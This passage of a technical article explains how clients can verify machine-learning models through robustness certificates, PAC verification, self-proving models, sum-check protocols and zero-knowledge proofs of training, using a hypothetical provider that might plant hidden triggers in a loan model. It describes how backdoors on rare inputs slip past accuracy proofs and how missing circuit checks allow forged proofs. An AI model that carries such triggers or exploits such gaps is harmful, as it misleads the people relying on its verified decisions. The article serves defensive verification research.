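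The certificate covers only triggers that change each value by at most 2/255. A bright pixel in the corner or a sticker on a stop sign changes a few values by much more than that. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, can provide robustness without access to the weights, but also only up to a chosen size of change.

### Proving a property of a secret model

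Formal verifiers need the model's weights, which Snoogle may refuse to hand over. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, lets a provider keep the weights secret and still prove local robustness around a given input. The provider commits to the weights, runs CROWN privately, and then produces a cryptographic proof that each step was correct. The client sees the input, the size of the permitted change, the network's architecture and the robustness claim.

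The difficult step is to prove that a straight line bounds a unit's output over a whole interval, which contains infinitely many points. For smooth, S-shaped units, Zhong and colleagues reduce this to checking four points. The gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the curve and line have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points. ReLU units need even simpler checks. The provider can search for good lines outside the proof, since the proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid.

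For a network with 2.9 million weights that reads handwritten digits, the provider needed 226 seconds on one processor core to prove robustness around one image, and the client needed about 10 seconds to check the proof. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds, so the provider's work took about 500 times as long with secrecy. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 weights because its work grew exponentially with the number of units. PANDA took 20 to 23 seconds per proof for the small sentence classifiers, which are probably closer in size to a loan model. At that rate, Snoogle could cover 10,000 applications in less than three days on one core.

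The proof applies to a version of the network with its numbers rounded to integers. Zhong and colleagues found that rounding had only small effects in their tests, but they did not prove that the original network is robust. The code they timed also used versions of the cryptographic protocols that are not zero-knowledge, and they estimate that full secrecy would slow the prover by a small constant factor. Azkaban, another 2026 system, accounts for rounding in its proof, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces much larger proofs. A third system, SecureCROWN, hides the client's input as well as the provider's weights, but it assumes that the provider follows the protocol, which a bank worried about Snoogle can't assume.

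PANDA is also incomplete because CROWN is, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove that a safe application is safe. The guarantee covers only the weights Snoogle committed to, so if the bank gets its decisions from Snoogle's servers, it needs separate evidence that those servers run the committed model.

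## Can a provider prove that the model, or a single answer, is correct?

A robustness proof depends only on the model's weights. Accuracy also depends on the distribution $D$ of loan applicants, which neither Snoogle nor the bank knows exactly, so a proof of accuracy has to use samples from $D$. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and colleagues define what such a proof should achieve. They call this goal PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples.

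### What PAC verification guarantees

The definition compares the provider's model with the best one in a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Let $\mathrm{err}_D(\mathcal{H})$ be the smallest error that any model in the class achieves. The bank chooses an error allowance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. It exchanges messages with the provider and then either rejects or accepts a model $h$, which should satisfy

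$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \leq \alpha\cdot\mathrm{err}_D(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon.$$

The factor $\alpha \geq 1$ depends on the protocol and is ideally 1. Completeness requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a bank dealing with an honest provider accepts a model that satisfies the inequality. Soundness requires that any provider, even one with unlimited computing power, has at most a probability $\delta$ of getting the bank to accept a model that violates the inequality. With $\alpha = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a dishonest provider has at most a 5% chance of getting the bank to accept a model more than one percentage point worse than the best.

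A test set alone does not give the bank this guarantee, because it measures the error of Snoogle's model but not of the best model in the class. To find the best model's error, the bank would seem to have to search the class, which is what it hired Snoogle to do. Learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. Testing one finished model takes only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, however large $d$ is. If the bank knew that some model in the class was almost perfect, a test set would be enough, because the bank could insist on an error close to zero.

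### A certificate that no model does much better

Goldwasser and colleagues show how a provider can prove that the whole class has a high error. Take the simplest loan model, which approves everyone whose credit score reaches some cut-off. Snoogle delivers a cut-off that gets 12% of applicants wrong and claims that no other would do much better. As evidence, it sends the bank two scores, 550 and 640, with two claims:

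- 6% of applicants score below 550 and repay.
- 6% of applicants score 640 or more and default.

A cut-off of 550 or above refuses all the low-scoring applicants who repay, and a lower one approves all the high-scoring applicants who default, so every cut-off gets at least 6% of applicants wrong. The bank can check this by counting how many of its own records fall into each group. With 10,000 records, the typical chance variation in each share is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the bank would notice a large exaggeration.

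This certificate still allows the best cut-off to have an error of 6%, half of Snoogle's 12%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an honest provider can always find a certificate for half the best cut-off's error, so the protocol works with $\alpha = 2$.

For a single cut-off, checking the certificate takes as many records as finding the cut-off would. Checking takes fewer records than learning when the model has many cut-offs, say one for each of $d$ postcodes. Snoogle then sends $d$ pairs of scores with the share of applicants that each pair covers. The bank only has to test whether the whole list fits its records, not estimate each share separately, and the number of records this takes grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 postcodes, $\sqrt{d}$ is 100. Learning the cut-offs without help takes a number of records that grows almost in proportion to $d$, even if the learner only has to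 come within a factor of two of the best error. The saving therefore comes from the provider's help and not from the looser target.

The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is much worse, because the number of records proven to be enough for the bank grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for learning. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors, there would have to be around 100 billion postcodes before the bank needed fewer records for the protocol than for learning. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better statistical test would reduce the exponent to 2. The honest provider also needs more records than learning takes, and the proven bound on that number grows slightly faster than $d^3$.

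### Borrowing a kind of data the client lacks

Some functions are easy to learn by choosing inputs and asking for their labels, but seem hard to learn from random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues study Fourier-sparse functions, which are weighted sums of a few parities. A parity indicates whether the number of "yes" answers to a chosen set of questions is odd or even.

A client who knew which parities mattered could estimate their weights from random examples. But a form with $n$ questions has $2^n$ parities, and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the important ones, needs labels for inputs it chooses itself. In the protocol, the client runs this algorithm and asks the provider for the labels. Among these requests it includes inputs from its own random sample, whose labels it already has. The provider doesn't know which ones these are, so if it lies often enough to mislead the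 algorithm, it risks contradicting a label the client has. With 100 questions and parities of weight 0.1 or more, the client catches such a provider with probability at least 1 in 4,000 in each round, and it runs thousands of rounds. The client then estimates the weights and builds the model itself.

The protocol assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely and has one correct label. It also requires the provider to be able to obtain the label of any input. A laboratory might be able to test any compound a client names, but Snoogle can't find out whether an invented applicant would have repaid a loan.

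Verifying a model does not always take less data than training one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every model approves exactly half of a fixed set of possible applicants. If everyone in the set deserves approval, the best model is the one that refuses the half least likely to apply. To check that a model is the best, the client must learn how often different people apply, which takes about as many examples as learning the model. This holds for any protocol with $\alpha = 1$ that returns a model from the class, whatever data the provider has. A client can still use fewer labels when unlabelled examples are easy to get, as they are for a bank that receives plenty of applications but waits years for the outcomes.

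Mutreja and Shafer (2022) later extended PAC verification to more general statistical algorithms, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol for the important parities in which the number of examples the client needs does not grow with $n$. For functions that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ questions, the paper gives a protocol in which the client needs on the order of $2^k$ examples. If only five questions out of a thousand matter, the client needs no extra examples for the other 995. The paper also gives a protocol for a class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone, though the client needs many more examples and gets a looser guarantee. All three protocols assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, and loan applications are not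 uniformly distributed.

Gur and colleagues also show that the problem becomes trivial if the honest provider has unlimited computing power, because a constant number of labelled examples is then enough for any class. The difficulty is finding protocols that an honest provider can run with realistic computing power.

### Measuring a score with the owner's help

An auditor who only wants to know a model's error rate can skip the comparison with the best model and measure the rate with the owner's help. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies this for any average of yes-or-no verdicts, such as the share of answers that are wrong or harmful. The auditor must accept a claimed rate that is off by at most some tolerance and reject one that is off by more than a larger tolerance, where $g$ is the gap between the two tolerances. An auditor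 working alone must evaluate the model on the order of $1/g^2$ inputs, but with the owner's help, on the order of $1/g$ is enough. For $g = 0.01$, that means about 100 evaluations instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

In a simple version of the protocol, the auditor draws 10,000 inputs and sends them to the owner, who returns a verdict on each. The auditor checks that the average matches the claimed rate, then saves work by re-evaluating only a few inputs chosen at random. To shift the average by 0.01, the owner has to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 verdicts, so each check has at least a 1% chance of finding a false one. The chance is at least 63% with 100 checks and 95% with 300. Couteau and colleagues' own protocol needs about the same number of evaluations but less communication.

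The auditor still has to draw about 10,000 inputs, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If the inputs come from a generator whose random seed the two parties can set, the auditor needs only about 100, but the result describes artificial data. The protocol is most useful when inputs are easy to collect but judging the answers takes a lot of work, for example when a doctor has to read each one. A bank that already has its customers' repayment records can easily evaluate a loan model on all of them, so it gains little from the protocol.

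Human judges also disagree. If the auditor's verdicts and the owner's differ by $\kappa$ on average, the protocol works only when $g$ is more than $2\kappa$. For $g = 0.01$, the two sides would have to disagree on fewer than one verdict in 200, which is hard to achieve when people are judging whether an answer is harmful.

### Why a proof of accuracy does not reach rare inputs

Snoogle does not have to cheat in any of these protocols to sell a faulty model. Let $h$ be an honest model, and let $h'$ be a version that differs from it only on a set of inputs with probability $p$. Then

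$$\mathrm{err}_D(h') \leq \mathrm{err}_D(h) + p.$$

If $h$ meets the required bound with at least $p$ to spare, $h'$ meets it too. Snoogle can then follow the protocol honestly and prove that the faulty model meets the bound.

For example, in the model with a cut-off for every postcode, Snoogle can set the cut-off for one small postcode so high that nobody there gets a loan. This barely changes the error, so the model still passes. The protocol returns only a list of cut-offs, and this restriction rules out some triggers, such as a hidden signature check, but not this fault.

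The bank could try to exclude such faults by demanding a smaller gap. To detect a 40-bit trigger's effect on the error rate, it would need $g$ below $2^{-40}$. Even with the owner's help, the bank would have to evaluate the model on about a trillion inputs, and the owner would have to evaluate it on about $10^{24}$. The owner's help removes only the extra evaluations that the model's ordinary errors make necessary. For the fault that raises the error from 5% to 5.1%, help cuts the bank's evaluations from about 190,000 to about 3,000, the number it would need if the model made no other errors.

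### A proof with every answer

Self-proving models attach a proof to each answer. Amit and colleagues presented the idea in 2024, and their paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). The user runs a verifier $V$, a fixed program that someone wrote for the task by hand and proved to be sound. The model produces an output $y$ for the input $x$, answers any questions that $V$ asks, and $V$ accepts or rejects. If $F^*(x)$ is the correct output, soundness means that

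$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } (x,y)] \leq s \quad\text{for every prover, every } x \text{ and every } y \neq F^*(x),$$

where $s$ is a small error probability. The data distribution does not appear in this condition. It matters only for the model's verifiability, which is the probability that the model convinces $V$ on an input drawn from $D$. An average-case measure thus describes how often the user gets a proved answer, while a worst-case guarantee covers every answer that $V$ accepts, up to the error $s$.

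Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model claims that the largest number dividing both 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, it supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier checks that

$$1\times 212 + (-1)\times 159 = 53$$

and that 53 divides both inputs. Any number that divides 212 and 159 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model that claimed 51 would fail because 51 does not divide 212. A model that claimed 1 would pass the division check, but it could not find suitable multipliers, because every such sum of 212s and 159s is a multiple of 53. In this case $s$ is zero, so no proof of a wrong answer exists.

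They trained small transformers (6.3 million weights) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. In a third method, the examples also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical way to calculate the proof.

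| Training method | Correct answers | Answers correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In a batch of 1,000 pairs, the last model would give about 960 proved answers, 26 correct answers without a valid proof, and 14 wrong answers. The verifier would reject all the wrong answers, but the user would also have to discard the 26 unproved correct ones. Plain transcript learning would mean discarding 385 correct answers. Verifier feedback improved on this without needing any example proofs, but the run took more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

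The guarantee holds for rare inputs because $V$ is separate from the model. Suppose Snoogle sold the divisor model with a hidden trigger. On a triggered pair, the model could output any number, but $V$ would do the same arithmetic as on any other pair and reject a wrong answer. The user doesn't need to know that a trigger exists, how rare it is, or whether anyone could detect it in the weights. Snoogle could still make the model fail to produce a valid proof on chosen inputs, but the user would see the rejection.

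This protection depends on running the verifier on every answer the model gives. Developers now commonly train language models against automatic checkers, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls this the dominant method for the later stages of training. Such training may raise the share of correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between self-proving models and earlier work that used verifiers mainly for training.

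### Which tasks have a verifier

Mathematics has many suitable verifiers, including programs such as Lean that check formal proofs line by line. Software can also be verified if someone has specified precisely what a program must do. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* trains models against verifiers that turn a program and its specification into logical conditions, which an automatic solver tries to prove. But a program can satisfy an incomplete specification and still do something harmful that nobody thought to forbid. The project also audits the finished programs, and the audit's result can override the verifier's.

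Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. To be useful in practice, a proof must be quicker to check than the problem is to solve, and an honest model must be able to learn to produce such proofs.

For tasks without a hand-written verifier, developers can try to learn one from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyses verifiers trained on step-by-step arguments that a perfect verifier has marked. With enough examples, the learned verifier makes few mistakes on new arguments from the same distribution. This guarantee is again only average-case, so a dishonest provider could search for unusual arguments that the learned verifier wrongly accepts and use those.

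Loan decisions lack the kind of verifier that self-proving models need, because an application form does not determine whether the customer will repay. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to tasks with several correct outputs or with degrees of error, but the input and output together must still determine the size of the error.

The bank could ask for something narrower, a proof that each answer is correct. Suppose its policy is to approve an applicant whenever some repayment plan fits both the applicant's budget and the bank's limits. Finding a plan may take a long search, but checking one is quick, so the model could attach a plan to every approval for the bank to check. Snoogle's profile-cleaning then couldn't get a customer approved if no plan fit, whatever digits the form contained. Refusals are harder to verify, because the model would have to prove that no plan exists. Without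 such a proof, Snoogle could still refuse everyone in the small postcode.

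## Can a provider prove that it ran the agreed training?

Suppose the bank supplies the data and specifies the training, so whether Snoogle followed the instructions is a question of fact. Repeating a random sample of training steps would probably miss a single false one, just as random tests would probably miss a rare input. If Snoogle falsified one of a million steps and the bank repeated 100 chosen at random, the bank would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the false one. Some proof systems, however, catch a single false calculation almost every time with only a few random challenges, because they make the provider encode the computation so that one error affects nearly every possible challenge.

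### A random test that finds a single error

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose Snoogle claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix},$$

or $AB = C$ for short. The last entry should be $3\times 6+4\times 8=50$. If the bank recomputes one entry chosen at random, it finds the error one time in four.

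A test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds does much better. The bank works modulo 101, meaning that it keeps only the remainder of each result after dividing by 101. It picks a random vector $r=(r_1,r_2)$ of numbers from 0 to 100 and checks whether $A(Br)$ equals $Cr$. With $r=(3,5)$, $Br$ is $(45,61)$, and

$$A(Br)=(167,379)\equiv(66,76),\qquad Cr=(167,384)\equiv(66,81).$$

The second entries differ, so the claim is false. For any $r$, the two sides differ by $(0,r_2)$, so the test misses the error only if $r_2=0$, which has probability 1/101.

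The bank never multiplies $A$ by $B$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes a billion multiplications, while Freivalds' test takes three million. If a single entry is wrong, recomputing one random entry would find it one time in a million. Freivalds' test misses it only one time in 101, or about one time in $2\times10^{18}$ with a prime modulus near $2^{61}$.

The same trick cannot find Snoogle's trigger. The trick works because an equation fixes every entry of the product, and multiplying by $r$ tests a mixture of all the entries at once. But no equation fixes the correct decision on every loan application, and each query to the model returns only one decision.

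### From one product to a whole computation

Polynomials extend this idea to longer calculations. The polynomial

$$f(x_1,x_2)=19+24x_1+3x_2+4x_1x_2$$

takes the four correct values 19, 22, 43 and 50 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1. If the last value were 51, the final coefficient would be 5 instead of 4. The two polynomials would then differ by $x_1x_2$, which is zero at only 201 of the 10,201 points modulo 101. One wrong value out of four has changed the polynomial at 98% of all points. Katz, in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, states the general rule. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a nonzero polynomial of total degree $d$ is zero on at most a fraction $d/p$ of all points.

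The sum-check protocol uses this rule to verify sums that are too long for the verifier to add up. Suppose Snoogle claims that the four values of $f$ add up to 34 modulo 101. The true sum is 134, which is 33 modulo 101.

1. The bank asks for the polynomial $f(X,0)+f(X,1)$. The honest answer is $41+52X$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 33, which would contradict the claim. Snoogle sends $41+53X$ instead, whose values add up to 34.
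2. The bank picks a random number for $X$, say 10. Snoogle's polynomial gives 66 there and the honest one 56. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so Snoogle almost always has another false claim to defend, here that $f(10,0)+f(10,1)=66$.
3. The bank asks for $f(10,X)$. The honest answer, $57+43X$, would again expose the lie, so Snoogle sends $62+43X$.
4. The bank picks $X=7$, for which Snoogle's polynomial gives 60. The bank computes $f(10,7)$ itself, gets 55, and rejects.

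Each extra variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only one round. With 40 variables, the bank can check a sum of about a trillion terms in 40 rounds. The protocol reduces the check to a single evaluation of the polynomial at a random point (a16z crypto, *The Sum-check Protocol*). Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, so the method suits neural networks.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 how to check an entire computation layer by layer. They write it as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications in which each layer takes its inputs from the layer below. The output is a sum over the operations in the layer below, so sum-check turns a claim about the output into a claim about that layer's polynomial at a random point. The parties repeat this until they reach a claim about the input, which the bank can check by evaluating the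 input's polynomial itself. If the claimed output was false, the bank's check will almost certainly fail.

According to lecture slides by Jin (2024), the prover's running time in this protocol is polynomial in the size $S$ of the circuit. The verifier's running time is the input length multiplied by a polynomial in $\log S$ and the number of layers. This saves the verifier a lot of time when the computation is wide and shallow. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a run of a million steps makes a circuit at least a million layers deep. The bank must also read the whole input, including the training data, which Snoogle may want to keep secret.

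### Short proofs of long runs

With commitments, the bank does not need to read the input. Snoogle commits to the polynomials that encode its data, weights and intermediate values. In the protocol's last step, Snoogle supplies the value at the bank's random point, along with a short proof that this value fits the commitment. Snoogle can also produce the challenges itself by applying a scrambling function such as SHA-256 to all the earlier messages. This is safe because Snoogle cannot predict or steer the result. It can then write out the whole proof alone, and anybody can check it later.

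A proof is called succinct if it is much shorter and quicker to check than the computation. Such a proof is usually sound only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could open a commitment to different contents. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* contrasts such "arguments" with interactive proofs like the layered protocol, which are sound against every cheating strategy. Adding random masking to the proof's messages can also make it zero-knowledge, so the bank learns nothing about Snoogle's weights.

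Recursion lets a single proof cover the whole run. Snoogle first proves that step one turned weights $W_0$ into $W_1$. It then proves that step two turned $W_1$ into $W_2$ and that it holds a valid proof of step one. Each later proof likewise covers one new step and the proof before it, so Snoogle delivers only the last proof, which is no longer after a million steps than after ten. A related technique, folding, merges the claims about two steps into one random combination, much as Freivalds' test combines the entries of a matrix, and leaves the computationally heavy proving to the end.

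### What the provider proves

Let $D$ now stand for the training data, $s$ for the seed that determines every random choice, and $W$ for the finished weights. Snoogle publishes commitments $c_D$, $c_s$ and $c_W$. The training program, including its settings, is public. A proof of training then establishes that Snoogle knows values $D$, $s$ and $W$ such that

$$D \text{ opens } c_D,\quad s \text{ opens } c_s,\quad W \text{ opens } c_W,\quad\text{and}\quad W=\mathrm{Train}(D,s).$$

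The word "knows" is necessary because many datasets can match the same short commitment, so proving that a suitable dataset exists would not show that Snoogle ever had it.

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a provider adapting a language model has only a negligible probability of passing such a proof's checks if it swaps in an unapproved example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. This includes the cost-cutting Snoogle that leaves out a tenth of the steps, which held-out validation could not catch. The proof does not cover how the model behaves on any input, so the agreed data, seed or program could still produce a faulty model.

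A proof of training can check the finished model instead of repeating the training in its original order. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, do this for XGBoost, a kind of model that a bank might use. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it. Finding the trees takes a search, but the prover already has them when the proof begins. It runs every training record through the committed trees to get the scores after each tree. It then shows, for each tree separately, that every split was the best available and that every final score follows from the records that reached it. *ZKBoost* proves that a model passes these checks exactly when the training program would have produced it. The program makes no random choices, so the statement being proved needs no seed.

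### Exact proofs of rounded arithmetic

Ordinary training uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of significant digits. The result therefore depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, $(1000+4)+4$ gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time, while $1000+(4+4)$ gives 1010. Computers that add the same numbers in different orders can get different weights from the same instructions. Melissaris and colleagues point out that the verifier therefore has no unique sequence of results to check against.

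The proofs described so far use whole numbers modulo a prime and have no rounding. As *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* illustrates, such a system can verify that $1.11\times2.22=2.4642$ but not that the product rounds to 2.46. Without rounding, the number of digits grows with every multiplication. A proof can imitate floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, but Melissaris and colleagues estimate that each operation then takes hundreds to thousands of constraints (equations the prover must satisfy).

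Most systems use fixed-point numbers instead, storing 1.11 as 111 and 2.22 as 222. The product is 24,642, and dividing by 100 gives 246, which stands for 2.46, with a remainder of 42. The prover supplies both numbers and shows that

$$24{,}642 = 100\times 246+42.$$

Snoogle must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise, it could choose a different quotient and adjust the remainder to match. This check alone is not enough. If the arithmetic is modulo 1,000,003, for example, a quotient of 10,246 and a remainder of 45 also satisfy the equation, because $100\times10{,}246+45=1{,}024{,}645$, which leaves 24,642 after subtracting 1,000,003. Snoogle could use this to "prove" that 1.11 times 2.22 is 102.46. Checking that the quotient is below 10,000 rules this out.

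Other functions need approximations. XGBoost converts a score $z$ into a probability with an S-shaped curve. ZKBoost replaces this curve with the straight line $(z+2)/4$ between $-2$ and 2, and with 0 or 1 outside that range. The approximation is close at $z=1$, where the line gives 0.75 and the curve gives 0.73, but less accurate at $z=2$, where the line gives 1 and the curve gives 0.88. Many proof systems for neural networks handle such functions with a lookup, in which the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

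With these changes, the provider proves that it ran a modified training program. For the bank to get what it agreed to, the agreement has to name that program. In ZKBoost's tests, the accuracy of the fixed-point version was within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's on every dataset. For example, on a dataset of 30,001 credit-card customers, 100 trees trained in fixed-point arithmetic predicted defaults with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for ordinary XGBoost.

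### When the circuit leaves out a check

The false product of 102.46 shows how one missing condition can undermine a proof even when its cryptography is perfect. Soundness ensures only that the prover's numbers satisfy the circuit's equations. If those equations also have solutions that no honest computation would produce, a dishonest prover can use one. Melissaris and colleagues found such gaps in earlier work on verified machine learning. A proof can compare two numbers by the sign of their difference, but a dishonest prover can reverse that sign by exploiting the wrap-around. In XGBoost, it could then pass off an inferior split as the best one. The fix required two extra committed values and three extra multiplications per comparison.

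Each check makes proving slower, so developers have a reason to leave some out. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, studied two widely used tools that turn trained models into circuits for proving individual outputs. In some circuits, nearly half of the constraints were redundant, meaning that the others already implied them. But removing two checks can be unsafe even when either could be removed safely on its own. Suppose a circuit requires $x+y=10$ and restricts both numbers to the range from 0 to 10. Either range check is redundant because the sum and the other range imply it, but with both removed, $x=1000$ and $y=-990$ would pass. Xue and colleagues' program removes a check only if it can derive the same restriction from checks that remain. It cut proving time by a third on average.

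Ordinary testing is poor at finding missing checks because an honest prover's numbers pass with or without them. The system works normally until someone submits a forged proof. Xue and colleagues note that attackers have already used such gaps in deployed proof systems to forge transactions. The bank therefore has to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the circuit, although one careful review can serve every client who uses it.

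### Proofs that tolerate rounding

A newer approach allows the proof to be approximate. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) generalises sum-check to claims that a sum is close to a stated value. In each round, the verifier accepts mismatches up to a tolerance $\delta$. If the prover's original claim is wrong by $\Delta$, the chance that the verifier accepts it depends on the ratio $\delta/\Delta$, so the protocol catches large errors more reliably than small ones.

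Exact sum-check relies on two different straight lines meeting at no more than one point. With a tolerance, a false line also passes wherever it is close enough to the correct one. The false line $41+53X$ from the earlier example differs from the correct line by $X$. If the bank draws $X$ uniformly from the real numbers between $-1$ and 1 and accepts mismatches up to 0.01, the false line has a 1% chance of passing the round. The error can also shrink from one round to the next. If the bank draws $X=0.4$, an error of 1 becomes 0.4, and over many rounds a prover might reduce it until it fits within the tolerance.

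Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the method to whole circuits, which Bitan and colleagues had left open. For a circuit $C$, an input $x$ and a claimed output $y$, the guarantee has two thresholds, $\Delta_0<\Delta$:

- If $|y-C(x)|\leq\Delta_0$, the verifier accepts an honest prover.
- If $|y-C(x)|>\Delta$, the verifier rejects every prover with high probability.

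Between the thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject. The protocol restricts every challenge to complex numbers of size 1, for which Das and colleagues can bound how much an error shrinks. They choose each layer's tolerance by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every layer down to the input.

This guarantee concerns the true result of the calculation, not the one a particular rounding procedure gives. But Das and colleagues can prove it only at a precision that grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For a circuit thousands of layers deep, that probably means numbers thousands of bits long, while ordinary training uses 16 or 32 bits. A better analysis might show that fewer bits are enough. For now, the guarantee suits shallow computations better than long training runs.

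### What proofs of training cost

The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, a talk on that work, Garg, Goel and colleagues report a test on 250,000 records with 1,024 features each. The next year, Kaizen and ZKAudit proved individual training steps of neural networks that classify images. VeriLoRA later extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion weights. It covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and changes only a small added set.

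The figures below for Kaizen and ZKAudit come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for VeriLoRA come from the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The researchers used different hardware, so small differences mean little. The last column shows the proving time divided by the time that ordinary training takes.

| What the provider proves | Model | Proving time | Data sent to the client | Checking time | Slowdown |
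|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, logistic regression | about 1,000 weights | about 1 hour, plus preparation | under 10% of the dataset's size | a few minutes | 1,200–1,800 times |
| One training step, Kaizen | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds | – |
| One training step, ZKAudit | 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds | – |
| One fine-tuning step, VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes | – | – | about 1,000 times |
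| Full training, ZKBoost | 100 trees of depth 5 | 22 minutes | 61 GB exchanged | 22 minutes | about 5,900 times |

At Kaizen's rate, a modest run of 1,000 steps would take ten days to prove, but proving time depends heavily on the network and the proof method. Melissaris and colleagues cite another system, zkDL, that proves a training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in under a second.

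ZKBoost is the closest of these to the bank's situation, and two of its five developers work at JPMorgan. Its proof for the credit-card data took 22 minutes. Ordinary XGBoost trained on the same data in 0.22 seconds. The fixed-point version, which the proof covers, took 6.83 seconds, so proving took about 190 times as long as training. Proving time is proportional to the number of trees but rises little with the number of records. However, the bank must stay online throughout and exchange 61 GB of messages with the provider, and it cannot pass the result on to a regulator as a file. Melissaris and colleagues suggest replacing this exchange with a short proof that anyone can check, though proving would be even slower.

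A bank that already has the data would do better to train the trees itself. The fixed-point version always gives the same result, so the bank could train for seven seconds and compare its trees with Snoogle's. For a model this small, a proof is worthwhile only if Snoogle must keep its data or model secret.

A proof that the client can check quickly would save it the high cost of retraining a large language model, but the provider has to pay to produce the proof. A LoRA run of 1,000 steps that normally takes two to four minutes would need 34 to 69 hours of proving at VeriLoRA's rate. If the plain run cost $100 in computing time, proving it on similar hardware would cost about $100,000. Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes so much longer. Graphics processors are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while the numbers in these proofs have between 31 and 256 bits. The prover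 must also account for every intermediate value. To prove one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, a system must allocate about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving less. The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the system covers only an evaluation of the finished model. The provider commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the provider then proves what score the committed model gets on it. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses, the provider cannot adjust the model to the test. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds and checking times of under half a second. These estimates add up separate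 measurements of the model's main operations and exclude the two to three and a half minutes it takes to commit to the weights. The auditor learns nothing about how the provider trained the model. In effect, this is held-out validation for a client who is not allowed to see the weights, so it can also miss misbehaviour on rare inputs.

If Snoogle keeps the model on its own servers, Garg and colleagues propose pairing a real proof of training with a proof for every answer the model gives. Both proofs refer to the same commitment, so the bank can confirm that the model deciding a loan is the one whose training Snoogle proved. Proving answers can be fairly quick for decision trees. Melissaris and colleagues cite a system that proved the accuracy of a tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 test records in about 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second per record. For a language model with 13 billion weights,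 Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass over 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes.

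## What can still be wrong after the training run has been proved?

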